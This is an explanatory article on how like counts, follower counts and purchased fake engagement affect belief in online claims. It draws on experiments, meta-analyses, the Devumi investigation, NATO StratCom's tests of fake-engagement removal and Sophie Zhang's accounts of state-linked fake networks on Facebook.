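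In *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media*, Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026) tested both comparisons in one experiment. They showed 165 people statements laid out as Instagram posts and asked whether each was true. The statements were obscure trivia, such as the false claim that women get hiccups more often than men. Half the participants saw no likes, and the other half saw a mixture of low counts (500 to 2,000) and high counts (20,000 to 80,000).

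Showing likes made no overall difference to how often people judged statements true. But among people who saw likes, the odds of a "true" answer were about a quarter lower when the count was low. They were also less confident in their judgements of posts with low counts. These effects were clearest for statements they hadn't seen before.

Repetition affected belief far more than likes did. Participants had read half the statements earlier in the session, and the odds that they judged a statement true were about seven times higher if they had seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Likes could therefore affect belief mainly indirectly. If a high count helps a false claim spread, more people will see it twice, and that repetition may increase their belief more than the count itself does.

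One experiment found that people believed a false tweet more when it showed high like and retweet counts than when it showed none. Shin, Wang and Lu (2022), in *Twitter and Endorsed (Fake) News*, showed 267 American Twitter users a tweet claiming that Bill Gates planned to use COVID-19 vaccines to implant microchips in people. Some saw it with 318,000 likes and 139,200 retweets, and the rest saw it without counts. Those who saw the counts rated the tweet about half a point more credible on a scale from 3 to 15. People who already thought that the pandemic was planned found the tweet much more credible than those who didn't, and this difference was far larger than the effect of the counts.

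That result is also uncertain, because the researchers asked only the people who saw the numbers to imagine that the tweet had gone viral, and this instruction may have caused some of the effect. They also excluded about 30% of the completed surveys because of failed attention checks or suspicious answers. The study used a single tweet, so it can't show whether the result would hold for a less notorious claim.

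| Experiment | High counts compared with low | Counts compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News visitors | No clear difference | Less belief with counts |
| Smaller follow-up | No clear difference | Slightly less belief, possibly by chance |
| Stump and colleagues | More belief with high counts | No clear difference |
| Shin and colleagues | Not tested | Slightly more belief with counts |

Showing counts has no consistent effect compared with hiding them. The experiments may disagree about high versus low counts because they gave participants different counts to compare. In the trivia experiment, everyone in the likes group saw many posts with high counts and many with low ones, so a low count stood out. In the Bad News experiment, most participants saw all but a couple of their headlines at the same level. A post with 1,500 likes was in the low range in the trivia experiment and the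 high range in the Bad News one. If people judge a count by the numbers around it, as they probably do in a real feed, the Bad News design would have missed much of the effect.

The trivia experiment also gave participants almost no other clues. The researchers chose statements that hardly anyone would know, and participants were no more likely to say "true" when a statement was true. The misleading headlines contained more clues, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories, and participants were already sceptical of them. The claim about onion tea is probably somewhere in between. Most readers don't know what onion skins contain, but many will doubt that anything clears an artery in a week.

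### Why likes may not look like believers

The Bad News paper argues that likes had so little effect because people are swayed by perceived consensus, their own estimate of how many others believe a claim, which likes may not change. In the smaller follow-up, participants estimated what percentage of Twitter users would find each tweet reliable. Their estimates were about the same whether the tweet had high counts, low counts or none.

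In another experiment, with 730 people, researchers stated other people's beliefs directly. Some participants read that a majority of earlier participants, always more than 72%, had judged a misleading headline reliable. Others read that a similar majority had judged it unreliable, and a control group read nothing about earlier judgments.

| What participants read | Share of the public they thought would believe the headline | Their own rating (1 to 7) |
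|---|---|---|
| Most people found it reliable | 61% | 2.83 |
| Nothing about other people | 49% | 2.34 |
| Most people found it unreliable | 32% | 2.23 |

Participants who read that most people trusted a headline trusted it more themselves than those who read the opposite. The statistical analysis suggested that the change in perceived consensus could account for the whole difference.

Two other groups saw comments instead of percentages. The comments implied, without saying outright, whether the headline was true. In one, a new mother reacted with horror to a claim about baby milk. Believing comments led to higher ratings than sceptical ones (2.48 against 2.30), but the difference was clear only after the researchers excluded people who had failed a question about what the comments implied.

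This fits Deutsch and Gerard's idea of informational influence, because a like is a poor sign of what other people think is true. A comment from someone who says the onion tea cured her father is a much more direct sign, even though it comes from one person. The like count also leaves out everyone who saw the post and ignored it. Jones, Diethei and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap on Twitter in *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media*.

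However, the researchers acknowledge that perceived consensus may not explain belief, because people who find a headline convincing may assume that others do too.

The two messages also had unequal effects. Reading that most people trusted a headline raised estimates of public belief by 12 percentage points and participants' own ratings by about half a point. Reading that most people distrusted it lowered the estimates by 17 percentage points but the ratings by only 0.11 points, which could be chance. If belief simply followed perceived consensus, ratings should have fallen more than they rose. They may have had little room to fall, since the control group's ratings were already near the bottom of the scale.

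Perceived consensus also can't easily explain why high counts increased belief in the trivia experiment. Likes may suggest agreement when a post only makes a factual claim, since there is little else in it to like. People can like a news headline for many other reasons, including anger at what it describes. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. If it is right, likes would increase belief most when a post contains little besides the claim.

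### How large the effect is on average

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, generally find that signs of popularity make information seem more credible, but only a little. Wang, Chu and Huang (2023), in *Do Bandwagon Cues Affect Credibility Perceptions?*, combined 161 results from 41 studies and found a small positive effect. It was stronger for marketing messages than for other topics, and stronger when the source was not an expert. The average may therefore overstate the effect for news and understate it for a wellness account with no medical training, particularly one that also sells products.

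*Factors Associated with Information Credibility Perceptions* (Ou and Ho, 2024) combined 85 studies of what makes information seem credible. The correlation between credibility and the number of people endorsing the information was 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in perceived credibility. The correlation was weaker in experiments than in surveys. Surveys can exaggerate the influence of likes, because people who already trust a message may be more likely to notice or remember its popularity.

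*Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?* (Sun and Xie, 2026) found a similar correlation of 0.125 between endorsement and the sharing of misinformation in a meta-analysis of 31 studies. The correlation with sharing was about twice as large for agreement with people's existing beliefs (0.249), and larger still for anxiety (0.343). Fact-checking labels were linked to less sharing (−0.115) about as strongly as endorsement was linked to more. A false health claim that frightens people and confirms their suspicions would probably spread fairly well without many likes.

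A meta-analysis of 18 experiments on "heuristic credibility cues", posted in June 2026, reports a small average effect for social cues (g = 0.185). This means that people who saw a social cue rated information 0.185 standard deviations more credible than people who didn't. If one person had seen a social cue and another hadn't, the first would give the higher rating about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the cue had no effect. The average for all cues was higher, at 0.307, because it included cues about the source, such as whether an expert or an official body had posted the information. Those cues had an average effect of 0.406.

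The 0.185 figure covers more than like counts, because the social cues in that analysis also included how recently a page was updated and how interactive it was. The analysis also found smaller effects in more recent studies. The paper suggests that people may have become more aware of these cues, although the year of publication explained only about 12% of the differences between studies.

These averages help explain why individual experiments disagree. When the true effect is this small, a study of a few hundred people can easily miss it or find it in the wrong direction, and details such as the wording of the instructions can outweigh it. The averages are less useful for deciding whether to hide counts. An experiment in which 10,000 likes increased belief compared with ten likes would raise the average, even if ten likes made people more doubtful than no count.

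The meta-analyses agree more clearly that the source matters more than the number of endorsers. In the studies that Ou and Ho combined, the perceived credibility of the source had a correlation of 0.42 with the perceived credibility of the information, about three times the correlation for the number of endorsers. If the onion-tea account's 80,000 followers make it look trustworthy, the follower count could do more to make the claim believable than the post's 12,000 likes.

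## Follower counts as a claim to authority

Each new post starts with no likes, but the follower count carries over from earlier posts. When the owner of the onion-tea account publishes her next remedy, her profile will still show 80,000 followers, including people who came years ago for a soup recipe. If she deleted the tea post, she would keep the followers it brought her. She can also quote the number in an email to a journalist, a publisher or a tea company, who may be impressed without reading her posts.

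Wies, Bleier and Edeling, in *Finding Goldilocks Influencers*, describe follower count as a main criterion advertisers use to screen influencers, the people they pay to promote products online. That is fairly sensible, because an advertiser is mostly buying reach. But a reader who wants to know whether onion skins clear arteries needs evidence that the author understands arteries, and reach is not evidence of that.

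### How followers attract followers

Accounts with many followers tend to gain new ones faster, a pattern network scientists call preferential attachment. The leading songs in the music experiment gained downloads in much the same way. More people can share a popular account's posts, so more strangers come across it, and some may take its follower count as a recommendation.

Suppose two equally good recipe accounts start with one follower each, and 998 people arrive one at a time. Each newcomer follows one of the two, with a probability proportional to each account's current follower count. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose either. If she chooses account A, it leads 2 to 1 and has a two-thirds chance of getting the next person. If that person also chooses A, it leads 3 to 1 and its chance rises to three-quarters.

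When the two accounts have 1,000 followers between them, every split from 1 and 999 to 999 and 1 is equally likely. About half the time, one account has at least three times as many followers as the other, although neither is better. If the newcomers had chosen by coin toss, each account would almost certainly have between 450 and 550 followers.

Luck matters much less once the totals are large. If an account with 80,000 followers competes with one that has 20,000, it will probably gain about 80% of the next 100,000 followers. Its share of the audience stays about the same, but its lead grows from 60,000 to about 120,000.

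Real accounts differ in quality, and real people unfollow, so the example exaggerates the role of luck. Part of the loop would continue even if platforms hid the totals, because a large account would still reach more people. There is only a little direct evidence that the visible number itself attracts followers. *(How) Does the Number of Followers Impact the Success of Influencer Marketing* (Cowan, Marder and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2021 study in which a higher count made people more likely to follow an influencer but less likely to visit a page, and a 2014 experiment by Jin and Phua in which people were keener to befriend a celebrity online when the celebrity had more followers.

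### What happens when only the number changes

In a Penn State experiment similar to the onion-tea case, researchers invented Twitter accounts for doctors and laypeople and gave them either 21 or 983 followers (Medical Xpress, 2012). Participants found health tweets most credible when a doctor with 983 followers had written them. A doctor's message gained credibility when a layperson with 983 followers retweeted it, but lost credibility when a popular doctor retweeted it. One of the researchers, S. Shyam Sundar, concluded that people seem to treat a layperson's following as a sign of trustworthiness.

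More followers don't always make an account's owner seem more credible. In *A social network as information*, Westerman and colleagues showed students one of six mock Twitter pages, with 70, 7,000 or 70,000 followers. Students trusted the owner most at 7,000, according to a scoping review, *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content*. They also rated the owner's expertise highest at that level. The number of followers didn't affect perceived goodwill, which is roughly whether the owner seems to care about other people.

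Jin and Phua found no such penalty with a celebrity account, which seemed more trustworthy and competent with 14.7 million followers than with a low number. Perhaps people expect celebrities to have millions of followers but wonder how an unknown person got 70,000. The scoping review suggests another explanation, the "snob effect", in which some people think less of anything too popular. The 7,000 figure is not a fixed threshold, because the participants were students judging Twitter accounts more than a decade ago, and what counts as a large following has changed since then.

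In Lee's Facebook experiment, covered in the same review, students found an answer more believable when its author had many followers, but they didn't rate it as clearly more accurate or trustworthy. In a thesis on Instagram influencers, Beyers (2020) found that a high follower count had no effect on how consumers responded.

A very large following can make an influencer seem remote. Wies and colleagues asked 151 Instagram users to imagine following an influencer, then say how likely they would be to like or comment on a sponsored post and how close they would feel to her.

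| Followers shown | Likelihood of engaging (1 to 7) | Felt closeness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,148 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| 220,000 | 3.90 | 2.99 |
| 3.1 million | 3.22 | 2.64 |

Engagement was higher for the smallest accounts than for the largest by about half a standard deviation. If one person saw the smallest follower count and another saw the largest, the first would be keener to engage about 65% of the time. Felt closeness statistically explained most of this difference, and explained it better than perceived expertise or status did. So people may engage less with a huge account without thinking its owner is any less competent.

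Wies and colleagues also analysed 802 Instagram marketing campaigns with more than 1,700 influencers. Likes on a sponsored post rose with the follower count up to about 1.9 million followers and then fell. Comments peaked at about 1.7 million, and tags of other users at about 1.1 million. Below those points, the larger audience more than made up for the weaker response of each follower. An account with 80,000 followers is far below all three peaks. Accounts with millions of followers differ from small ones in many other ways, so the campaign data alone can't isolate the effect of the visible follower count.

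Cowan and colleagues list 16 studies of influencers. More followers generally helped in six, hurt in four, made no overall difference in four and had mixed effects in two. Most of these studies measured responses to advertising, such as liking a product or intending to buy it, and only a few measured credibility. One found that a large following increased people's intention to buy from most influencers but reduced it for those who promoted green products, because people trusted these influencers more when they had fewer followers. A home-remedy account might likewise benefit from seeming small and sincere.

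Researchers have also varied how many accounts a person follows. In the experiment by Westerman and colleagues, account owners seemed more competent when they followed about as many accounts as followed them. In apparent contrast, *The Positive Effect of Not Following Others on Social Media* reports that, among accounts that already had a substantial following, those that followed fewer people seemed more influential, and their posts got more likes and retweets. The paper's explanation is that following few people suggests independence.

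Both results could be right, because a person can seem influential without seeming competent. But neither ratio is good evidence for a claim about arteries, since the owner of the onion-tea account could look more important just by unfollowing 5,000 people.

### Titles, famous friends and blue ticks

A professional title alone can make a post more credible. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, showed 180 people medical posts on X and measured how much each post changed their trust in its claim. When the sender's display name included "Dr." or "MD", people moved on average about 18% of the way from their earlier view to complete trust, compared with 0.3% without a title. Neither a relevant medical background in the profile nor a link to a scientific source made a clear difference.

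It is a little worrying that anyone can type "Dr." into a display name, while a link at least lets readers check the claim. Li and colleagues simulated a network in which malicious accounts spread the opposite of what experts believed. In the simulation, stopping these accounts from posing as experts did more good than reducing their number.

Approval from a famous person is another possible credential. Mena, Barbe and Chan-Olmsted (2020), in *Misinformation on Instagram*, showed 479 American Instagram users a made-up post saying that the Galápagos Islands would ban tourism for two years. Different groups saw the post with a like from Bill Gates, Oprah Winfrey or Ellen DeGeneres, with more than 500,000 likes, with both, or with neither. The post's average credibility was 4.69 out of 7 with the high like count and 4.45 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

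The celebrity's like seemed to matter more. People who trusted the celebrity rated the post 4.85, compared with 4.08 among those who distrusted the celebrity or felt neutral. Mena and colleagues conclude that a trusted endorser makes misinformation more credible.

Their comparison doesn't quite show that, because they couldn't assign trust at random. Someone who trusts Bill Gates may also be more inclined to trust a post about giant tortoises, whoever liked it. The experiment did randomise whether a celebrity's like appeared at all. The published averages imply that the post scored roughly 4.65 with a celebrity's like and 4.5 without one, so a celebrity's like may have helped no more than the 500,000 likes did.

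Other evidence does suggest that it matters who is vouching for a post. *What Do We Mean When We Talk about Trust in Social Media* (2023), a systematic review, cites research in which people's trust in a post depended on the strength of their relationship with the person who posted it. In the vaccine-microchip experiment by Shin and colleagues, the influence of a retweet by a close contact or celebrity depended on what users thought of that person. A follower count can't create trust in this way, because the reader doesn't know the 80,000 people in it.

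Unlike follower counts, verification badges used to reflect a check by the platform. Twitter introduced its blue tick in 2009 to show that prominent accounts belonged to the people or organisations they named. The tick made impersonation harder, though it never meant that an account was accurate. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the tick for about $8 a month. Within days, somebody bought one for an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The real company apologised for the confusion.

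Twitter removed most of the old, unpaid ticks in April 2023. A tick now mainly showed that someone had paid, but it looked almost exactly like the old one, which had meant that Twitter had checked the account holder's identity. The European Commission found this design deceptive in 2025. In 2024, X also began giving its paid features, including the tick, to accounts with more than 2,500 followers who were themselves paying subscribers, so an account's followers could earn it a second sign of authority besides the follower count.

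Even a verification tick that readers take seriously may have drawbacks for an influencer. Beyers found that the tick made the influencer seem less similar to her audience, and similarity improved credibility. A tick based on accuracy would be more useful to readers than one based on payment or fame. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports an experiment with a simulated social network in which showing people information about each source's credibility helped them tell true posts from false ones.

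### What 80,000 followers are evidence of

A follower count does contain some information. It gives a rough idea of how many people an account can reach directly, which matters to a charity publicising a vaccination clinic. It is also weak evidence of a track record, since disappointed followers can leave. Someone with a large audience also has more to lose from a public mistake, and more people might notice it.

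Some researchers also treat follower counts as a sign of authority. *Seeing and Believing* (2021) proposes a method for scoring the trustworthiness of Twitter users that includes follower count in its measure of reputation. The paper justifies this partly by citing an earlier finding that credibility rises with follower count. If that finding refers to credibility in the eyes of other users, the argument is circular, because the score would partly measure how trustworthy an account looks.

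A follower count is useful evidence of competence only if competent people are more likely than incompetent ones to attract a large following. Even then, it may not help much if incompetent people are far more numerous. Suppose a doctor's account is twice as likely to reach 80,000 followers as a wellness account run by someone with no medical training, but there are 20 times as many of these wellness accounts. Among the accounts that reach 80,000 followers, untrained owners would still outnumber doctors by ten to one.

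The follower count may also reflect a track record in something other than remedies. People follow the onion-tea account for its recipes, photographs or humour, and they can be right that these are good. The count also includes people who follow the account to mock its remedies and any fake followers the owner has bought.

An account can also gain followers without becoming more reliable. *The (Mis)Information Game* describes a simulated social network in which 201 people responded to true and false health claims. The researchers told about half of them to gain as many followers as possible and the rest to behave as they normally would. Those told to gain followers shared about 70% more true posts and about 70% more false ones, although they believed the false claims no more than the others did. They ended up with 18% more followers than the others but almost the same credibility score. That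 score rose when participants endorsed true posts and fell when they endorsed false ones. Because the researchers had set the rules so that sharing attracted followers, the study shows only that follower counts can rise without a matching rise in credibility, not how often this happens.

The argument from accountability holds only if followers check what an account posts. Geeng, Yee and Roesner (2020) secretly made false posts appear in the feeds of 25 Facebook and Twitter users, as if people they followed had posted them. Some participants said they did not investigate because they took posts from people they trusted at face value. An account's most loyal followers may therefore be among the least likely to catch its mistakes.

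Belle Gibson, an Australian wellness blogger with about 200,000 Instagram followers, claimed to be treating terminal brain cancer with diet and alternative therapies. Penguin published her cookbook without requiring her to substantiate the medical claims, and Apple promoted her app. In 2015, after journalists investigated, she admitted that she had never had cancer. Her following probably helped make her look like a safe choice, but so did the app's sales and the appeal of her story, and nobody can now separate their effects.

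Russian operatives ran the Twitter account @TEN_GOP while posing as Tennessee Republicans. It attracted more than 100,000 followers, according to a 2018 US indictment, and members of Donald Trump's campaign shared its posts. The official-sounding name must have helped, but the account would have been much easier to recognise as a fake if it had had few followers.

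## Fake followers, fake likes and coordinated campaigns

The owner of the onion-tea account could have earned her 80,000 followers through years of recipes or bought them in an afternoon. Fake engagement consists of likes, follows, views or shares that somebody has bought, automated or coordinated to look like independent interest. A fake follower adds one to the total just as a real one does, so readers can't distinguish them by the number alone.

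### Why counts are worth forging

Someone who takes 12,000 likes as evidence is assuming that 12,000 people each made up their own mind. *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* describes this assumption of independence as a key weakness in how people interpret counts. The assumption is already partly wrong when real people copy each other, and it is entirely wrong when one operator forges all 12,000 likes, which then reflect at most one person's opinion.

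In the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, compared fake accounts to the paid crowds of the old eastern bloc. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu needed a real crowd of about 100,000 people for his final speech, and they turned on him halfway through. Online, Zhang said, a small number of people can easily pretend to be a very large number, and fake accounts never turn on the person who runs them.

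Fake approvals have the most influence when they come first. If the first two patients in the waiting room are stooges who say yes to the tea, and Cara takes them for ordinary patients, she will say yes whatever her own evidence suggests. Everyone after her will say yes for the same reason.

Feeds are messier, but early likes have a similar advantage there. Fifty fake likes are only 0.4% of the onion-tea post's final 12,000, but in the first ten minutes they could be all the likes it has. They may also influence the ranking system while it has little other data about the post. The Irish Times' *The numbers game* reports that Julian Tempelsman, co-founder of a security firm, told the New York Times that platforms use follower counts as one factor in what they recommend.

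Avram and colleagues, who ran the Fakey game, say most disinformation campaigns use fake accounts to make content look viral, and that it actually goes viral once enough people are fooled. This is plausible, but their experiment measured how players reacted to random engagement counts and didn't track whether any real campaign spread this way.

### What Devumi sold

The most detailed picture of the market comes from a New York Times investigation of Devumi, a US company that sold Twitter followers and retweets. In *The Follower Factory*, Confessore, Dance and colleagues (2018) estimated that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had supplied more than 200 million followers, which means it sold each account about 57 times on average. Many of the accounts followed roughly 2,000 customers.

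Reporters opened a test account and paid $225 for 25,000 followers, according to The Irish Times' *US company sells over 200 million twitter followers*. The first 10,000 or so had photographs, full names and often a believable biography. The other 15,000 had no pictures, and their names were jumbles of letters and numbers.

At least 55,000 of Devumi's fake accounts used the names, pictures and other details of real Twitter users, including children. One copied Jessica Rychly, a Minnesota teenager, and promoted Canadian property investments, cryptocurrency, a radio station in Ghana and, while she was still at school, pornography. Fake followers can therefore harm people who have no connection with the buyer or the audience.

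Most of the best-known customers were selling products, services or themselves. Several said their careers had come to depend partly on looking influential. Marcus Holmlund, a freelance writer, said a supervisor at a modelling agency had told him to buy followers or find another job, so he paid for them himself every month. Once some people in a profession inflate their numbers, the honest ones look less successful than they are, which puts more pressure on them to buy followers too.

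Buying followers was common. The Times reported that Devumi had more than 200,000 customers. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, later counted over 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and over 32,000 sales of YouTube views. These figures are hard to reconcile, probably because one covers something the other leaves out.

### Buying likes to see who removes them

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a research centre in Riga, has repeatedly bought fake engagement since 2019 to test how well platforms remove it. Its researchers publish harmless posts from accounts they have made up, buy likes, comments, views and followers from commercial sellers, and check weeks later what is left. They know the engagement is fake because they paid for it, which is a big advantage over most research on bots.

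In the first test, $330 bought 3,500 comments, 25,000 likes, 20,000 views and 5,000 followers, and about 80% of the likes were still there a month later, PYMNTS reported. The researchers also flagged a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% of those were still active three weeks later, according to NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*.

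*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the most recent test, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers paid a few hundred euros and received more than 100,000 fake likes, comments and other interactions from 30,011 accounts on seven platforms.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
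|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the publication gives both) |

Platforms removed an average of 50% of the fake accounts, compared with 13% in 2024. VKontakte explains part of the increase, but the average for the other six platforms is still about 43%. TikTok and Instagram removed fewer than half of the fake accounts.

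The two columns don't match. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, yet 70% of their engagement stayed. Bluesky deleted more than half the accounts with no drop in engagement, but the researchers checked engagement a week before they checked the accounts, so some accounts may have disappeared in between. If a platform deletes a fake account but leaves its like in the total, readers still see an inflated count.

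Sellers delivered about 76% of the orders within three days, down from 96% in 2024. Slower delivery makes fake likes less useful, because early likes have the most influence. Removing fake likes after several weeks does much less good, since most people who were going to see the post have probably seen it by then.

Reporting the fake accounts helped only a little. Facebook did best, removing nearly a quarter of the reported accounts within five days, while X removed 2.5%. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues gave TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others.

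Views were especially cheap, at about 156,000 for ten euros on X. A view count would help readers interpret the likes on the onion-tea post, but only if the views are real.

### What 80,000 fake followers would cost

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, so sellers of fake accounts need large supplies of working numbers. These sellers also sell the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these codes across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

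The average price of a verification code in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high price in Japan to expensive SIM cards and photo identity checks. Across all countries, a code cost about $0.08 for Meta's platforms and $0.10 for X, but $1.02 for WhatsApp.

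At the 0.9 cents per follower charged for the Devumi test order, the owner of the onion-tea account could buy all 80,000 followers for about $720. Making 80,000 Facebook accounts herself would cost $6,400 at 8 cents per code, if every code worked. In the Cambridge team's trials with US Facebook accounts, codes from one seller worked more than 90% of the time and codes from another only 21%. If sellers charge for codes that fail, she would pay about $7,100 with the better seller and $30,500 with the worse one.

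A wholesaler can charge so much less because it reuses the accounts for many customers. Even if 80,000 accounts cost $30,500 to make, that is only about $15 per customer when 2,000 customers share them. If the platform deleted the accounts after ten customers, the cost would rise to $3,050 per customer. Higher code prices would therefore discourage this trade more if platforms also deleted fake accounts quickly.

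This comparison is rough because the prices come from different years and platforms. It also leaves out the cost of operating the accounts, the wholesaler's profit and the customer's risk of embarrassment if someone finds out.

Estimates of the sellers' income are even rougher, because most sellers take cryptocurrency and mix customers' money together. Latvia's financial intelligence unit tried to trace StratCom's ten payments to sellers and could reliably follow only four. One seller, apparently based in Russia, had received about $265,000 at a single address in just over two years, in payments that averaged $390. It may well have used other addresses. It was very busy in 2024, when many countries held elections, and its business fell sharply afterwards. The timing suggests that some customers were political but doesn't identify any.

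### Political customers

After the first test, NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement was for commercial purposes, such as promoting businesses. But it also found purchased engagement on 721 political pages and 52 government pages, including two presidents' accounts.

Devumi had political customers too. According to The Irish Times, an editor at China's state news agency, Xinhua, paid for hundreds of thousands of followers and retweets. An adviser to Lenín Moreno, now a former president of Ecuador, bought tens of thousands for Moreno's campaign accounts during the 2017 elections.

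In StratCom's 2025 test, the accounts that liked the researchers' harmless posts also promoted political content. On X they reposted criticism of the European Union's Digital Services Act and of the Biden administration, while on Bluesky they followed accounts critical of Donald Trump. Others followed Indian politicians on Facebook or reposted pro-Kremlin material on VKontakte. Praise for China's military strength appeared on four platforms. The researchers can't tell whether anyone paid for this activity. A seller might have its bots follow popular political accounts so that the bots look like ordinary users.

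In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the average price of a phone code rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the Cambridge team found no link with elections for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign that wants to look local has to buy local numbers. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was opened in Russia. The researchers think influence campaigns caused the price rises, which seems likely, but the prices alone don't establish what buyers did with the accounts.

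### What Sophie Zhang found at Facebook

Zhang's disclosures give the best evidence of how governments have used fake engagement. She joined Facebook in January 2018 to work on ordinary fake likes and follows, most of which were not political, and looked for political cases in her spare time. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) reports that when Facebook fired her in 2020, she posted a 7,800-word memo to colleagues on her last day. The Guardian's *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* (2021) drew on internal documents about more than 30 cases in 25 countries. It found that Facebook acted quickly in places such as the United States, Taiwan and Poland, and slowly or not at all in many poorer countries.

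In Honduras, Zhang found thousands of fake accounts that supported the president. She told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that Facebook took nine months to start investigating and eleven and a half to remove the network, which came back immediately. Everyone she spoke to agreed that it was terrible, but they did not agree that it was a priority.

The network in Azerbaijan existed to harass opponents of the government. Zhang alerted managers in August 2019, and in October 2020 Facebook announced that it had removed more than 8,000 accounts and pages linked to the ruling party. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that the campaign was back in less than six months. Fake likes can't harass anyone on their own, but a journalist who receives hundreds of hostile comments has to deal with them whether or not anyone else thinks they are genuine.

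Zhang noticed that Facebook often found it easier to remove fake accounts with no direct link to a politician than accounts with an obvious link. She thought this rewarded politicians for cheating openly. At Facebook, the people who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for good relations with governments, and she suggested separating these jobs.

In her experience, real people who believed what they were saying spread most misinformation, while fake accounts mostly spread harmless messages, contrary to a common belief. If tens of thousands of fake accounts post "Cats are adorable", the engagement is fake even though the statement is true. Forged likes on the onion-tea post would likewise be a separate problem from its false claim about arteries.

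Her team's ordinary work also uncovered real people whose accounts had become part of the trade. In Rest of World's *I saw millions compromise their Facebook accounts to fuel fake engagement*, she describes this practice as rare in the West but common in Latin America, Asia and elsewhere. People signed up for "autolikers", programs that promised them likes in exchange for access to their accounts, then used those accounts to like other people's posts. Willison (2021), in *9th June 2021*, quotes her view that this was "possibly the largest single source" of inauthentic activity on Facebook at the time.

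### Whether forged engagement works

Fake engagement can produce real engagement. In the experiments described earlier, one fake upvote raised a comment's final rating, and a false popularity ranking of songs came partly true. But the vote experiments added only a single vote to a comment or post in an active community. It isn't clear that 5,000 bought likes would have a proportionally larger effect, or any effect, on a post that few real people see.

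The evidence from buyers is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes conflict. A producer of adult films told the New York Times that his purchased followers had generated more than enough new revenue to cover their cost. Holmlund, who had bought them for the modelling agency, called the business "a total scam" that didn't increase engagement. Neither could know what would have happened without the purchases.

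Both may be right, because a follower count can impress people without producing any likes. Suppose an account has 20,000 real followers and its posts get 600 likes each, a rate of 3%. If the owner buys another 60,000 followers who do nothing, the rate falls to 0.75%. The total of 80,000 may impress a journalist who glances at the profile, but an advertiser who calculates the rate may become suspicious.

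StratCom's tests measured how much fake engagement arrived and how much stayed, but not how real users responded, so they don't settle the question. In the part that comes closest, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues ran adverts from fake accounts and expected the views and likes to come naturally. For €130 they got 206,234 views but only 200 likes, or about one like per thousand views. Fake accounts can therefore buy a large audience cheaply through a platform's own advertising system, but few of those viewers will necessarily engage. The researchers also ordered fake comments on the adverts but didn't report whether these changed how real people reacted.

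There is even less evidence that forged engagement changes opinions. In the experiments on belief, high counts had small and inconsistent effects, mostly on how people judged a headline or a piece of trivia minutes later. None of the experiments showed that a purchased count changed anyone's vote. StratCom buys engagement only for non-political posts. A proper test would add forged likes to some real political posts but not others and then survey their readers, which would mean deceiving voters.

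Zhang described a British parliamentary candidate who received a large number of fake follows from accounts in Bangladesh before the 2019 general election. Zhang was sure the follows had no effect on the result, but thought fake popularity could matter when several parties compete for similar voters. A voter who wants to back the pro-European candidate with the best chance might see on Facebook that one has 1,000 followers and another has 8,000. That voter could switch candidates without changing her mind about any policy, so a survey of policy opinions would not detect the switch. The argument is sensible, but no experiment here tested it.

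Fake likes and followers may also make people distrust genuine counts. Zhang thought this was a serious harm, especially in authoritarian countries, where a stranger who praises the government might be an informer or a fake account. In the experiment described earlier, reminders about manipulated likes made people doubt even a post that had none, which gives her view some support. Fake likes could therefore reduce trust in real news even if nobody believes the fake counts.

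### How detection works and how it goes wrong

A well-made fake account can be hard to recognise on its own. One that copied Jessica Rychly's name, photograph and biography promoted customers for almost two years before Twitter's systems flagged it. Investigators can learn more by looking at how accounts act together.

Suppose a Canadian property firm, a Ghanaian radio station and a cryptocurrency promoter each have one in 10,000 Twitter users as followers. If these interests are unrelated, only one user in a trillion would follow all three. If 500 accounts do, the most likely explanation is that someone controls them, especially if they all followed the same account within an hour. Detection systems look for such patterns by linking accounts that repeatedly act on the same posts, at the same times or with the same wording, and then examining any group with far more links than chance would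 produce.

Genuine users can also behave alike, because their interests are often related. Three knitting shops may share hundreds of followers without any fraud, and a singer's fans may all like a new video within minutes. Investigators have to decide how much similarity to treat as suspicious, and raising that threshold to avoid flagging enthusiasts means missing more careful forgers.

Real people can also behave the way bots are expected to. Shortly before the 2019 British election, many Facebook users posted the same false story about an incident at a Leeds hospital, each claiming to have heard it from a good friend who was a senior nurse there. The identical wording made people suspect a bot campaign, but Zhang and her colleagues found no evidence of fake accounts. People had copied and pasted the story. Zhang added that the lack of evidence didn't prove there were no fake accounts.

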